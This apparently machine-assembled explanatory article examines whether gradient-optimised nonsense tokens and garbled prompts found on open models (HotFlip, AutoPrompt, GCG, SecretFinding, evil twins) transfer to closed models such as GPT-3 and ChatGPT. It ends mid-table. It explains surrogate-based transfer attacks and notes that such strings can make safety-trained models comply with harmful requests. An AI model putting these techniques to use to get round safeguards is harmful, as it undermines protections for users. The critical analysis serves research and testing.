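# Whether hidden token meanings found in one language model carry over to closed models such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT

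## Tokens, gradients and what it means for an input to transfer

Language models are programs that take in text and predict how it continues. Some respond to text that looks absurd to people as if it had a definite meaning. A model's answer may stay the same when an important word is replaced with a nonsensical one, or the model may answer a line of garbled characters as it would a plain English question. A hidden token meaning is a stable effect of this kind that a human reader would not expect from the text. *Investigating the Existence of "Secret Language" in Language Models* (Wang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) claims that examples from small open models also worked on the versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT available in mid-2023. Both are OpenAI products that outsiders can use but not inspect.

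The claim matters mostly to people who test closed models from outside. They cannot search these models directly for odd inputs, so they search an open model and hope the findings carry over. How often that works depends on the kind of effect, the pair of models, and the baseline for the success rate.

### From text to numbers

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single symbols. The list of available tokens, the vocabulary, usually comes from byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common strings end up as one token and rare ones as several. The procedure can also produce odd tokens. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that the vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, contains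 the usernames of individual Reddit users. Vocabularies also differ between models, so a string that is one token in one model may be three in another.

The model then converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The rest of the computation is arithmetic on these lists, using a much larger set of numbers called weights, which are also learned in training. The output is a set of probabilities, one for each possible next token in a language model or each possible label in a classifier.

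The loss is a single number that measures how far the output is from some chosen output. For a classifier the usual formula is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability of the chosen verdict. If p is 1, the loss is 0. If p is 0.6, the loss is 0.51, and if p is 0.1 it is 2.3.

The gradient gives, for each number in an embedding, the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly and everything else stayed the same. One forward pass through the model computes the loss, and one backward pass computes how much each number contributed to it. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, while a search for strange inputs keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the text.

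### Changing a word while the verdict stays

For example, a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative is given a review from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard research collection. The review reads "a remarkable 179-minute meditation on the nature of revolution", and the classifier labels it positive. The task is to replace "remarkable" with a token that means something else without changing the label.

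To see how a gradient helps, suppose that embeddings have only two numbers (all the figures here are invented). The embedding of "remarkable" is e_old = (1.0, 0.2). The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.6, so the loss is 0.51, and the gradient at this word is g = (−0.5, 0.8). For any candidate token with embedding e_new, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

(e_new − e_old) · g

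where the dot means: multiply the matching entries and add the products. Two candidates are on the table, one at (0.9, −0.4) and one at (0.2, 0.3).

- For (0.9, −0.4), the difference from e_old is (−0.1, −0.6), and the estimate is 0.05 − 0.48 = −0.43.
- For (0.2, 0.3), the difference is (−0.8, 0.1), and the estimate is 0.40 + 0.08 = +0.48.

With (0.9, −0.4), the loss should fall to about 0.08, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92 for "positive". With (0.2, 0.3), it should rise to about 0.99, a probability of 0.37, and the prediction would flip. The search therefore keeps (0.9, −0.4).

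It then runs the model on the altered review, because the estimate may be wrong. A gradient gives the slope at one point, and swapping a token moves the input to another point, where the slope may be quite different. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the new word means something different, so that needs a separate check.

The task is easy because the verdict stays positive as long as p is above 0.5, which corresponds to a loss below 0.69. Any token that raises the loss by less than 0.18 meets this condition.

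Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced this estimate in *HotFlip* as a way to attack text classifiers. One forward and one backward pass rank every possible swap, whereas trying each one in a ten-token review, with a vocabulary of 50,000, would take half a million runs. They wanted to change the classifier's verdict while keeping the text's meaning, the reverse of the task above, so they picked the swap with the largest predicted rise in loss. This proved hard on film reviews, where they allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. One or two swaps changed the verdict on 41 reviews, 2% of the test reviews that the classifier had got right.

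Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the same idea to write prompts, the texts that set a language model a task. Their program starts by attaching a few placeholder tokens to every review. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for one of them, runs the model on each shortlisted token, keeps the best and repeats. (The shortlist needs only e_new · g, since e_old is the same for every candidate.) *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes the procedure as lowering a loss, and drops any candidate that doesn't lower it. For RoBERTa, an open model, the best string that Shin and colleagues found for judging film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it RoBERTa judged 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a sensible sentence that the researchers had written themselves.

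Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, belongs to the same family. It computes gradients at every position of a prompt and swaps tokens one after another to reduce the loss. Any such search produces an optimised prompt.

The "secret language" search is a related method. The paper that introduced it was later retitled *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023), where "obstinate" means that the output stays the same when it should change. The program represents the chosen word as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, adds random noise to that list, and uses the gradient to adjust the noise for up to 1,000 steps. The token with the largest entry becomes the replacement. A synonym dictionary and a question to GPT-2 then help filter out replacements that mean the same as the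 original.

### Open and closed models

The estimate uses the embeddings and the gradient, which both come from inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) defines the usual terms for levels of access. White-box access gives a tester the weights, the gradients and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. With black-box access, a tester can only send queries and observe the outputs.

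Some forms of access fall between black-box access and access to gradients. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which ranks forms of access for auditors and places black-box access at the bottom, also lists access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. These help a tester see how close a guess came, but they do not give the direction of the next guess, so the tester still has to try swaps one at a time. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their gradient search succeeded far more often than a black-box method that changed characters at random and queried the classifier after each change.

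OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 but released GPT-3 through an API instead, as it recounts in a comment to the US government on open model weights. This API lets other programs send requests to OpenAI's servers. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) quotes the company describing it as "text in, text out". VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reports that safety was one of OpenAI's reasons, because a company can cut off a harmful API user but cannot take back published weights. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it again kept the weights private. In April 2025, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced a future open language model as the company's first since GPT-2, in a statement the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog.

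Nobody outside OpenAI could run a gradient-guided search on GPT-3 or ChatGPT. An outsider can run the search on an open model, the source model, and paste the resulting text into the closed one, the target model. If the text has the same effect there, it has transferred. An open model used this way is called a surrogate. The target receives only the text, which its own tokenizer splits again, possibly into tokens quite different from those the search selected.

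### Three things called hidden meaning

"The same effect" is ambiguous here because researchers have described at least three different observations as hidden meanings or secret vocabularies.

If a model's output stays the same when a word is replaced, that is evidence that the model is insensitive to that swap in that sentence, but not yet that the two words mean the same thing to it. In the film review above, Wang and colleagues replaced "remarkable" with "improper", and their classifier, a version of the open model Electra, still returned "positive". The word "meditation" may have been enough to determine the classification, in which case almost any replacement, or a blank, would have given the same result. Their comparison method suggests that something like this happens often. It replaced words with their antonyms, without using gradients, and still left the classification unchanged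 for 50.08% of the test reviews. The gradient search reached 97.53%, which is a real improvement, but it should be measured against that 50.08% baseline rather than zero.

A garbled prompt can lead a model to produce the outputs that a readable prompt would have produced. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) built such prompts with GCG in *Prompts have evil twins*. The garbled text must carry some information about the topic, since a model that ignored it would have no reason to write about, say, star formation. But that information can be readable. The garbled counterpart of "Describe the star formation process" still contains the words "of stars". A matching output is therefore evidence about the prompt as a whole, and further tests are needed to show that a particular strange token contributes anything.

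Some strings change a model's behaviour, making it do something it otherwise would not do. In a mild case, the five stray tokens of the AutoPrompt string led RoBERTa, which had no special training on film reviews, to fill in a blank with a word that revealed the reviewer's opinion. In the cases that worry safety researchers, a string makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Such results support the claim that a string can control a model's behaviour, but the string may not stand for anything a person could put into words.

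These claims do not support one another. A model could give the same answers after many word swaps but fail to understand garbled prompts, or it could understand garbled prompts and still refuse them. If GPT-3 gives the same answer after a word swap, that is no reason to think a string that weakens an open model's refusals will also weaken GPT-3's.

### Counting transfer

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify pictures by altering them so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. Other networks misclassified some of the same altered pictures, even networks trained on entirely separate data. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) then showed transfer between quite different kinds of classifier. They used it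 against commercial systems, and Amazon's misclassified 96.19% of the altered inputs and Google's 88.94%.

The researchers obtained those last figures after sending each commercial system 800 queries and training their source model to imitate the answers. An attacker who trains a model independently "relies somewhat on luck", according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow's overview of the field. Wang and colleagues took their substitutions from GPT-2 and RoBERTa and did not train an imitation of GPT-3 or ChatGPT, so they relied somewhat on luck.

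Papernot and colleagues defined the transfer rate as the share of inputs made to fool one model that also fool another, and reported it beside the success rate on the source model. They had tuned their methods until nearly every input worked on the source model. Searches on language models often have a much lower success rate, and then it matters a good deal whether the transfer rate is a share of all the inputs or only of those that worked on the source model.

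Suppose a search on an open model yields 100 strings, and 80 of them work on that source model while 40 work on the target model. The researchers also try 100 random strings of the same length on the target, and 25 work.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source rate | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Raw transfer rate | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Control rate on the target | 25 / 100 | 25% |
| Gain over control | 40% − 25% | 15 percentage points |
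| Transfer rate among strings that worked on the source, if 36 worked on both | 36 / 80 | 45% |

The last row depends on how many strings worked on both models, which the totals do not show. Only 20 strings failed on the source, so at least 20 of the 40 that worked on the target must also have worked on the source. The overlap can therefore be anything from 20 to 40, and the rate anything from 25% to 50%. If the overlap were 32, the target success rate would be 40% both for strings that worked on the source (32 of 80) and for strings that failed on it (8 of 20). Success on the source would then not help predict success on the target, even though the raw rate of 40% looks respectable.

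The gain over control comes closest to what people mean by transfer, but the estimate is imprecise. With 100 strings in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gain runs from roughly 2 to 28 points.

The right control depends on the kind of effect. For a word swap, the control is a random word in the same position, or no word. For a garbled prompt, it is a random string of tokens, and preferably also the recognisable fragments on their own. For a string that changes behaviour, it is the same request with a random string attached, and again with nothing attached. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool one network. The altered digits also fooled a differently built network 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half of the data 5.9% of the time. Their control, random noise of about the same strength, caused errors of 2.6% and 2.4%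 on those two networks, so the first effect was large and the second small.

The control also has to get as many attempts as the search did. Wang and colleagues ran their search ten times on each sentence and counted a success on the source model if any run produced a working replacement. This is a legitimate way to measure whether such replacements exist, but it raises any method's success rate. If the random strings in the invented example each got ten independent attempts, with a one in four chance of success per attempt, 94% of them would succeed too.

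## The claim about GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the DALL-E 2 finding behind it

The idea of a hidden vocabulary comes from a 2022 paper by Daras and Dimakis. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* reported that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew birds when given the prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais". In their July 2023 abstract, Wang and colleagues suggested that language models also have a hidden vocabulary, which lets them interpret absurd inputs as meaningful concepts. Their evidence was of a different kind and in one respect weaker.

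### Garbled captions in DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 usually garbles the writing in its pictures. Daras and Dimakis, who had only black-box access, asked it for pictures with text, using prompts such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", and then entered the garbled words as new prompts. "Vicootes", from the farmers' subtitles, produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Repeating the farmers prompt gave "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs. A prompt for two whales talking about food gave "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced seafood.

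About half of the pictures for the "Contarra" string showed bugs or pests, and most of the rest showed other animals. The bird string was more reliable and also worked inside longer prompts, although in some artistic styles it produced flying insects. When Daras and Dimakis joined the two strings with the word "eating", only some pictures showed birds eating bugs.

They give no success rate for the bird string and don't say how many strings they tried. They write that some strings produced unrelated pictures, and that finding robust ones took a lot of experimentation. The missing numbers matter because DALL-E 2 draws something for every prompt, so anyone who tries enough garbled strings and keeps those with a recognisable theme will end up with a short list of strings that seem to have meanings.

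Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, accepted that the effect was real but argued in an online thread that it had little to do with the writing in the pictures. On his account, DALL-E 2 combines letters too crudely to spell consistently, so the "secret words" are random strings that differ every time. A random string can still map to a consistent region of the embedding space. If he is right, DALL-E 2 responds to "Apoploe vesrreaitais" as it does to any input, without having a private vocabulary that it both writes and reads.

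Saying that this string "means" birds is also too strong. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that DALL-E 2 can give even an ordinary English word more than one role in a picture. It can draw both senses of an ambiguous noun, or let one word alter two different objects. It is therefore more accurate to say that the string makes pictures of birds likely.

### Bird families and made-up words

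The most specific objection concerns the string's spelling. DALL-E 2 processes prompts with CLIP, an OpenAI model that was trained to match pictures with captions. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, pointed out that CLIP's tokenizer gives "Apoploe vesrreaitais" opening tokens in common with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of the swift and weaver bird families. He thought this might at least partly explain the birds, and that the phrase "hidden vocabulary" might therefore be misleading.

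Daras and Dimakis had looked for misspelt foreign words among their strings and found none. They conjectured that CLIP's vector for the string lies close to its vector for "bird". The two accounts are compatible, since shared tokens would be one reason for the vectors to be close. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would change "apo" and "plo", leave the rest of the string alone, and check whether the birds disappear.

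Millière showed that parts of real words can be enough to make DALL-E 2 draw what those words name. He cut up the words for "birds" in German, Italian, French and Spanish (Vögel, uccelli, oiseaux, pájaros) and joined pieces of them into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. The same method gave him made-up words for butterflies, lizards, rabbits, cliffs and firefighters. It worked even when he didn't cut the words where the tokenizer would have.

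He also made up words that contain no meaningful part of any real word but look as if they belong to a particular field. Latin-looking species names produced living things, and "vacyloraxin" produced pictures associated with medicines. In the 2022 finding, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" also looks vaguely like Latin, and the pictures that didn't show bugs mostly showed other animals. If Latin-looking nonsense tends to produce animals anyway, the bird string should be compared with other Latin-looking nonsense, some of which will produce birds by chance.

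Millière then tried his words on DALL-E mini, a separate image generator with a different design, different training data and a different tokenizer. Many worked on both models. Others did not:

| Made-up word | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | butterflies | butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | butterflies | mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizards | houses |

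Both words in the first two rows contain pieces of the German, Italian and Spanish words for "butterfly" (Schmetterling, farfalla, mariposa), and the one that failed on DALL-E mini also has a piece of the French "papillon". Building a word from real words therefore does not guarantee that it transfers. Millière suggests that the houses may still make sense, because the two words look French and the houses did too. DALL-E mini may have responded to the general look of the word, while DALL-E 2 responded to its parts. He presents sample pictures without success rates, so his results show that such words can transfer but not how often they do. A person who knows the languages can work out where these words came from, which makes them less hidden than the vocabulary Daras and Dimakis described.

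### How SecretFinding works

Wang and colleagues posted their paper on 24 July 2023. On 18 August they replaced it with a revision titled *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models*. Some of the work is older, since their examples site, *SecretLanguage* (anonauthors, 2023), has files from 17 January 2023.

In the July abstract, Wang and colleagues ask whether the phenomenon exists in different language models and whether it depends on a specific context. They called their search program SecretFinding in July and GradObstinate in August.

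1. It picks the word that contributes most to the model's output. To measure this it uses integrated gradients, which start from a blank version of the sentence, with placeholder tokens in every position, and move gradually to the real one. For each number x_i in a word's embedding, the contribution is

   IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

   Here x is the real input, b the blank one and f the model's output. The integral averages the gradient over the whole path, and the first factor is the distance travelled. The sum over all the numbers in the embedding is the word's score.
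2. It writes the chosen word as a list with a 1 at that word's own entry and 0 everywhere else, and adds a random number between −1 and 1 to each entry. The result is a blend of the whole vocabulary. No one could type it, but the model can still do its arithmetic on it.
3. It runs the model on the blend and computes a loss that measures how far the output is from the output for the original sentence. Then it adjusts the noise z by the rule

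   z ← z − η × sign(∂loss/∂z)

   so that every entry moves by the same small amount η, in the direction that should lower the loss.
4. It stops as soon as the blend gives the original output, or after 1,000 steps.
5. It takes the token with the largest entry as the replacement and applies the filter (the synonym dictionary and GPT-2).

If the model gives the original output for the first blend, the stopping rule ends the loop after one small adjustment, and the replacement is close to a random pick. This will happen most often where the chosen word makes little difference to the output. The program still returns its token, and the researchers count a success if the output stays the same.

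The filter is also weak. It uses GPT-2 in place of a human judge, although OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to continue text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, define an obstinate example by three conditions: the rules allow the change, the model's output stays the same, and the correct output, as judged by a human, changes. The filter tests whether a sentence's meaning has changed, which can happen without changing the correct output. Wang and colleagues concede that their examples do not always meet the last condition, as Chen and colleagues had conceded about their own.

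### Five models on five tasks

Each model had further training on one task. The researchers used up to 10,000 examples from each part of a collection, or 1,000 for pictures, and altered one text while leaving any accompanying text or picture alone. Success meant an unchanged output in at least one of ten runs. These are the rates on test or validation data:

| Task | Model | Possible outputs | Antonym swap | One word replaced | Ten words replaced |
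|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive or negative? | Electra | 2 | 50.08% | 95.77% | 93.35% |
| MRPC: do two news sentences mean the same? | ALBERT | 2 | 0.58% | 97.73% | 87.88% |
| SNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | DistilBERT | 3 | 24.13% | 94.51% | 59.30% |
| SQuAD: which phrase in a passage answers the question? | RoBERTa | any phrase in the passage | 5.22% | 89.32% | 18.30% |
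| MSCOCO: which picture fits the caption? | CLIP | any picture in the set | 3.60% | 100% | 100% |

(The last two columns come from the appendix. The main results give 97.53% for SST-2 and 95.77% for MRPC, so the paper has the two tasks the wrong way round in one of the two places. The SQuAD figure for ten words rests on 1,000 questions.)

The search scores far higher than antonyms, but antonyms are the replacements most likely to change a verdict. Random words would be a fairer comparison and would probably score higher than antonyms. The 0.58% for MRPC is also hard to take at face value, because it would mean that ALBERT's verdict changed almost every time a word was replaced with its antonym. More likely, many important words in news sentences, such as names, have no antonym, and those sentences were counted as failures.

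The last column is more informative because, with ten words gone, often little of the original sentence remains. The success rate barely drops where there are two possible outputs, but it falls to 59% where there are three and to 18% where the model has to pick out a phrase. A model that always gave the same label for nonsense would match the original output about half the time with two evenly used labels and a third of the time with three. The search does better than this, so it does find nonsense that pushes the output the right way. However, pushing a model towards one of two labels takes much less information than a sentence contains.

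CLIP is the exception, because it picked the same picture every time, even with ten words replaced. That is unlikely to happen by chance when there are many pictures, so the nonsense must contain something specific to the picture, at least for CLIP. This gives some support to Daras and Dimakis's conjecture, because DALL-E 2 uses CLIP to read its prompts. It does not support the claim about GPT-3 and ChatGPT, because Wang and colleagues took the replacements for those models from GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

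### Ignored words

Wang and colleagues reason that if they change one sentence of a pair, leave the other alone and get the same output, then the old and new sentences are the same to the model. One of their own examples shows why this doesn't follow. It pairs the SNLI sentence "An Asian man is surfing" with a description of a man at high altitude aiming a gun, and DistilBERT classifies the two as contradictory. When the search replaces "Asian" with "pi", DistilBERT gives the same output. That output is correct whatever "pi" means, because the man with the gun still isn't surfing, so it doesn't show what "pi" means to the model.

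The mistake can matter for one of the ethical problems they list, which is that ALBERT and DistilBERT treat "Asian" as equal to "worst". It would be disturbing if a model had learned that. But if the evidence is that the output didn't change after the swap, it may only show that the man's origin made no difference to the verdict, which is how we would want the model to behave.

Earlier research had found this kind of insensitivity without any strange tokens. As Wang and colleagues recount, Feng and colleagues (2018) removed parts of the input, and Welbl and colleagues (2020) studied deleted and reordered text. Niu and Bansal (2018) added negations to sentences or replaced words with their antonyms, and several dialogue models kept giving the same replies. Hidden meanings cannot explain the deletion results, because a deleted word leaves no token. The August revision puts the new results in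 this line of research and calls them "over-stability", a better name for them than "secret language".

Simple controls would separate the two explanations. One is to delete "yoga" from "The women are doing yoga". If the output stays the same, it is no surprise that it also stays the same for "The women are doing burg". Another is to put a random token in the same position, with the same filter and the same ten attempts. The most informative sentences are those in which deletion and random tokens change the output. If "burg" preserved the output in those sentences, it would carry some of the meaning of "yoga" for the model.

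A third control is a task with many possible answers where the swapped word is the only clue. One could ask a model what equipment people need for burg, or ask it to define the word. A reply about mats and stretching would be hard to attribute to guessing. The DALL-E 2 test was similar, because "Apoploe vesrreaitais" was the entire prompt and the picture could have shown anything.

Wang and colleagues compared their search only with antonyms, and their main experiments did not include deleting words or replacing them at random. Although SQuAD and MSCOCO have many possible answers, the model still receives the rest of the question or caption when one word changes, and on SQuAD it also receives the passage. In one SQuAD example, the search replaced every word of "What radio network carried the Super Bowl?" with nonsense, and RoBERTa still answered "Westwood One". The passage is about Westwood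 One's broadcast and opens with its name, so RoBERTa might have given the same answer without any question.

### Swaps carried between open models

To see whether a replacement depends on its context or on the model, Wang and colleagues took seven of them and applied each to every sentence that contained the original word. The counts show how many outputs stayed the same:

| Swap | Source model | ALBERT on MRPC | DistilBERT on SNLI | RoBERTa on SQuAD |
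|---|---|---|---|---|
| yoga → burg | DistilBERT | 0 of 0 | 162 of 231 | 10 of 11 |
| people → async | DistilBERT | 163 of 163 | 45,946 of 47,947 | 1,759 of 1,759 |
| boy → unsett | DistilBERT | 25 of 25 | 29,782 of 32,066 | 69 of 69 |
| scientists → sunderland | ALBERT | 8 of 8 | 58 of 63 | 50 of 96 |
| because → resistance | ALBERT | 74 of 74 | 1,510 of 1,587 | 166 of 221 |
| year → Pref | RoBERTa | 460 of 460 | 749 of 797 | 2,311 of 4,442 |
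| 50 → title | RoBERTa | 180 of 180 | 160 of 230 | 313 of 467 |

They conclude that the replacements do not depend on the model and may not depend on context, because the replacements keep working elsewhere. The rates are high, but they look like the rates one would get from words that matter little.

ALBERT kept its verdict in all 910 MRPC cases, whichever model the swap came from. A result that uniform suggests that ALBERT rarely changes its mind over one word of a news sentence, whatever the new word is. (It also makes the 0.58% for antonyms look even less like a measure of ALBERT's behaviour.)

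The SQuAD results are odder, because swaps from other models worked better on RoBERTa than its own did. The two swaps from RoBERTa preserved its answer in 2,624 of 4,909 cases, or 53%, while the five from other models did so in 2,054 of 2,156 cases, or 95%. If the search discovers what a token secretly means to its source model, the swaps should work best on that model. The pattern is easier to explain by looking at which words were replaced. Without "year", a "What year" question no longer specifies what kind of answer is needed, while "How many people" still calls for a number when "people" becomes "async". Seven hand-picked swaps can't settle this, and most of the 2,156 cases come from replacing "people". Counts for random tokens would have helped a lot.

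### Six questions for GPT-3 and ChatGPT

For the closed models, Wang and colleagues sampled "several" questions from SQuAD. People chose the most important words in place of the integrated-gradients score, and the researchers replaced those words with substitutes from GPT-2 or RoBERTa. They gave GPT-3 the original and altered questions after an instruction to answer the question, and gave ChatGPT the questions directly. Neither model received the Wikipedia passage that goes with each question.

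They call this a case study and show six questions. They don't give a success rate, the exact number of questions tried, the model versions or the test dates. Yet the August abstract reports a high success rate on other models, "including even GPT-3 and ChatGPT".

| Question | Swapped words | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the Amazon rainforest in English | English → Repl | same answer | same answer |
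| How people cleared forest for crops in the Amazon forest | amazon forest → am104141 | same answer | same answer |
| Who designed the Turner and Vernon galleries, built in 1858–9 | Turner → Herm, Vernon → a row of symbols | same answer | did not understand |
| What a and b represent in a Gaussian integer expression | Gaussian integer expression → eless rand Blueprintued | different answer | did not understand |
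| What sits on top of the Main Building at Notre Dame | top → gib Logo | same answer | same answer |
| One serious side effect of over-using antibiotics | What → Brady, side → Godd | different answer | same answer |

The first four sets of substitutes come from GPT-2 and the last two from RoBERTa. Each closed model kept its answer on four of the six questions, but these are published examples, so the count cannot be used as a transfer rate.

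Some of the questions can be answered without the swapped words. "Amazonia" is still another name for the Amazon rainforest if the word "English" is removed from the question. Slash and burn is a fair answer to a question about clearing forest for crops anywhere. A question about the over-use of antibiotics suggests resistance as an answer with or without the word "side". In the two questions that ChatGPT could not follow, the swap removed the names of the galleries and the name of the mathematical object, leaving too little information to answer them. GPT-3 did answer the mathematical question, but it said that a and b were a lower and an upper bound. If "eless rand Blueprintued" had meant "Gaussian integer expression" to GPT-3, it should have repeated its earlier answer about real and imaginary parts.

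GPT-3 named Charles Barry in answer to both the original and the altered question about the galleries. This looks like the best case for a hidden meaning, but the altered question still asks who designed galleries from 1858–9, and Barry may have been GPT-3's guess for any building of that period. ChatGPT answered the original question with a different architect, Sydney Smirke, so at least one of the two models got that question wrong.

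Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because the models are biased towards popular concepts, and "Amazon forest" is a more common phrase than "Turner" or "Gaussian integer expression". They attribute ChatGPT's replies that it didn't understand to its additional training on human feedback. Both suggestions are plausible, but a bias towards popular concepts would lead a model to fill a gap with the most familiar answer whether the gap held a special token or was empty.

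The July abstract also mentions a discussion of remedies and of a possible link with memorisation, the tendency of models to reproduce text from their training data. The main text of August leaves remedies to later work, perhaps by training models on the altered examples, and unfortunately no longer discusses memorisation, which could explain some of the unchanged answers. SQuAD is public, and a model trained on its questions might need only a fragment of one to reproduce the answer. The Notre Dame question is evidence against word-for-word recall, at least in that case. SQuAD's answer is a golden statue of the Virgin Mary, while GPT-3 and ChatGPT both answered "Golden Dome", before and after the swap. The words "Main Building at Notre Dame" seem to have been enough for both models to answer from general knowledge of a famous building. Six more queries to each model, with blanks in place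 of the swapped words, would have tested whether the remaining words were enough to produce the same answers.

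## Garbled versions of ordinary prompts, tried on fourteen models

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT six questions, each with only a few garbled words. Melamed and colleagues garbled whole prompts, measured how well each one worked, and tried 100 of them on fourteen models. They presented the work in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They call a prompt an "evil twin" if people can't read it but it makes a model give much the same answers as an ordinary prompt.

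### How alike two prompts are

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Write P(d | p) for the probability of answer d after prompt p. If q is the original prompt and p is a candidate replacement, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL = average of [ln P(d | q) − ln P(d | p)]

where the average runs over the answers that the model gives to q. The KL is zero if every answer is exactly as likely after p as after q. It grows as the usual answers to q become less likely after p.

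In an invented example, a model answers q with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. One candidate prompt gives A 60%, B 10% and other answers 30%. Its KL is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.37. A second candidate gives A 10%, B 20% and other answers 70%, and its KL is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0 = 1.66. The first candidate is the better replacement because its KL is lower.

Averaging over every possible answer is impractical, so Melamed and colleagues averaged over a sample of 100 answers to each original prompt. The search can change p but not q, so ln P(d | q) is constant, and minimizing the KL means maximizing the average of ln P(d | p). A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this is the same as finding the prompt under which the whole sample of answers is most likely, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. In the invented example, a sample of eight As and two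 Bs has a probability of 0.6⁸ × 0.1² = 0.00017 under the better candidate and 0.1⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0000000004 under the worse one, so the prompt with the lower KL also has the higher likelihood. The search requires only the answers to q, not q itself.

Melamed and colleagues took 100 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and ran the GCG search on Vicuna-7B (version 1.5), an open chat model from 2023. Some searches started from arbitrary tokens and others from a readable prompt guessed by OpenAI's GPT-4. To get each guess, the researchers showed GPT-4 the sampled answers, asked for five prompts that could have produced them, and picked one at random.

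*PROPANE*, an early version of the same paper (Melamed, Kim and colleagues, 2023), compared the two starting points for the search. Starting from arbitrary tokens did about as well as GPT-4's guesses, while starting from GPT-4's guess improved on it for about 92 of the 100 prompts.

### The star-formation prompt

One of the original prompts was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a KL of 16.3. The search started from that guess and arrived at "Produ bundculestukcation of stars efect", which had a KL of 4.4. So the garbled prompt matched the original much more closely than GPT-4's readable question did.

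Raising e to the power of each figure converts it to a ratio of probabilities. A typical answer to the original prompt was about 81 times less likely after the garbled prompt and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question. These factors are large because they apply to whole answers. In a 100-token answer, each token would be on average about 4% less likely after the garbled prompt and 15% less likely after the question.

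The appendix lists other attempts at the same prompt:

| Prompt | Origin | KL |
|---|---|---|
| What is the star formation process? | another guess by GPT-4 | 0.7 |
| Produ bundculestukcation of stars efect | search from a GPT-4 guess | 4.4 |
| stronom hoofnaragotequectionroduction simaterial formed | search from arbitrary tokens | 5.3 |
| Describe the process by which a star is formed. | another guess by GPT-4 | 13.2 |
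| What leads to the creation of new stars? | the guess that the search improved to 4.4 | 16.3 |

The comparison of 4.4 with 16.3 shows that the search found a prompt that beat one particular paraphrase. It is not evidence that Vicuna responds better to gibberish than to English in general, because the best prompt in the table is plain English.

The high KL of 13.2 for "Describe the process by which a star is formed" is also odd, because that prompt asks for the same thing as the original. The KL depends on the exact wording of the answers as well as their content. If the original prompt usually leads Vicuna to open with "Star formation is", a paraphrase that leads to a different opening gets a high KL even if the explanation is the same.

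A low KL can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose a garbled prompt produced the original's answers one time in 81 and led to unrelated text the other 80 times. Its KL would be ln 81, or 4.4. Melamed and colleagues chose the KL partly because it limits how far two distributions can differ. By Pinsker's inequality, the two distributions' probabilities for any set of answers differ by at most √(KL/2). At a KL of 4.4 that limit is 1.48, which is no constraint because probabilities never differ by more than 1. Someone therefore has to read the answers to see whether they match the original's.

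### Ratings on other models

To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues sent fourteen models 100 prompts that they had optimised on Vicuna-7B, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 3, with 3 the best. Ratings work for closed models because they require only the text of an answer, whereas calculating the KL requires the probability that the model gives to a supplied answer.

These are the results for five closed models, in the versions available in 2024, and for Vicuna itself. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for samples of 100.

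| Model | Answers with the top rating, out of 100 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 75 | 66–82 |
| Vicuna-7B (source model) | 71 | 61–79 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 63 | 53–72 |
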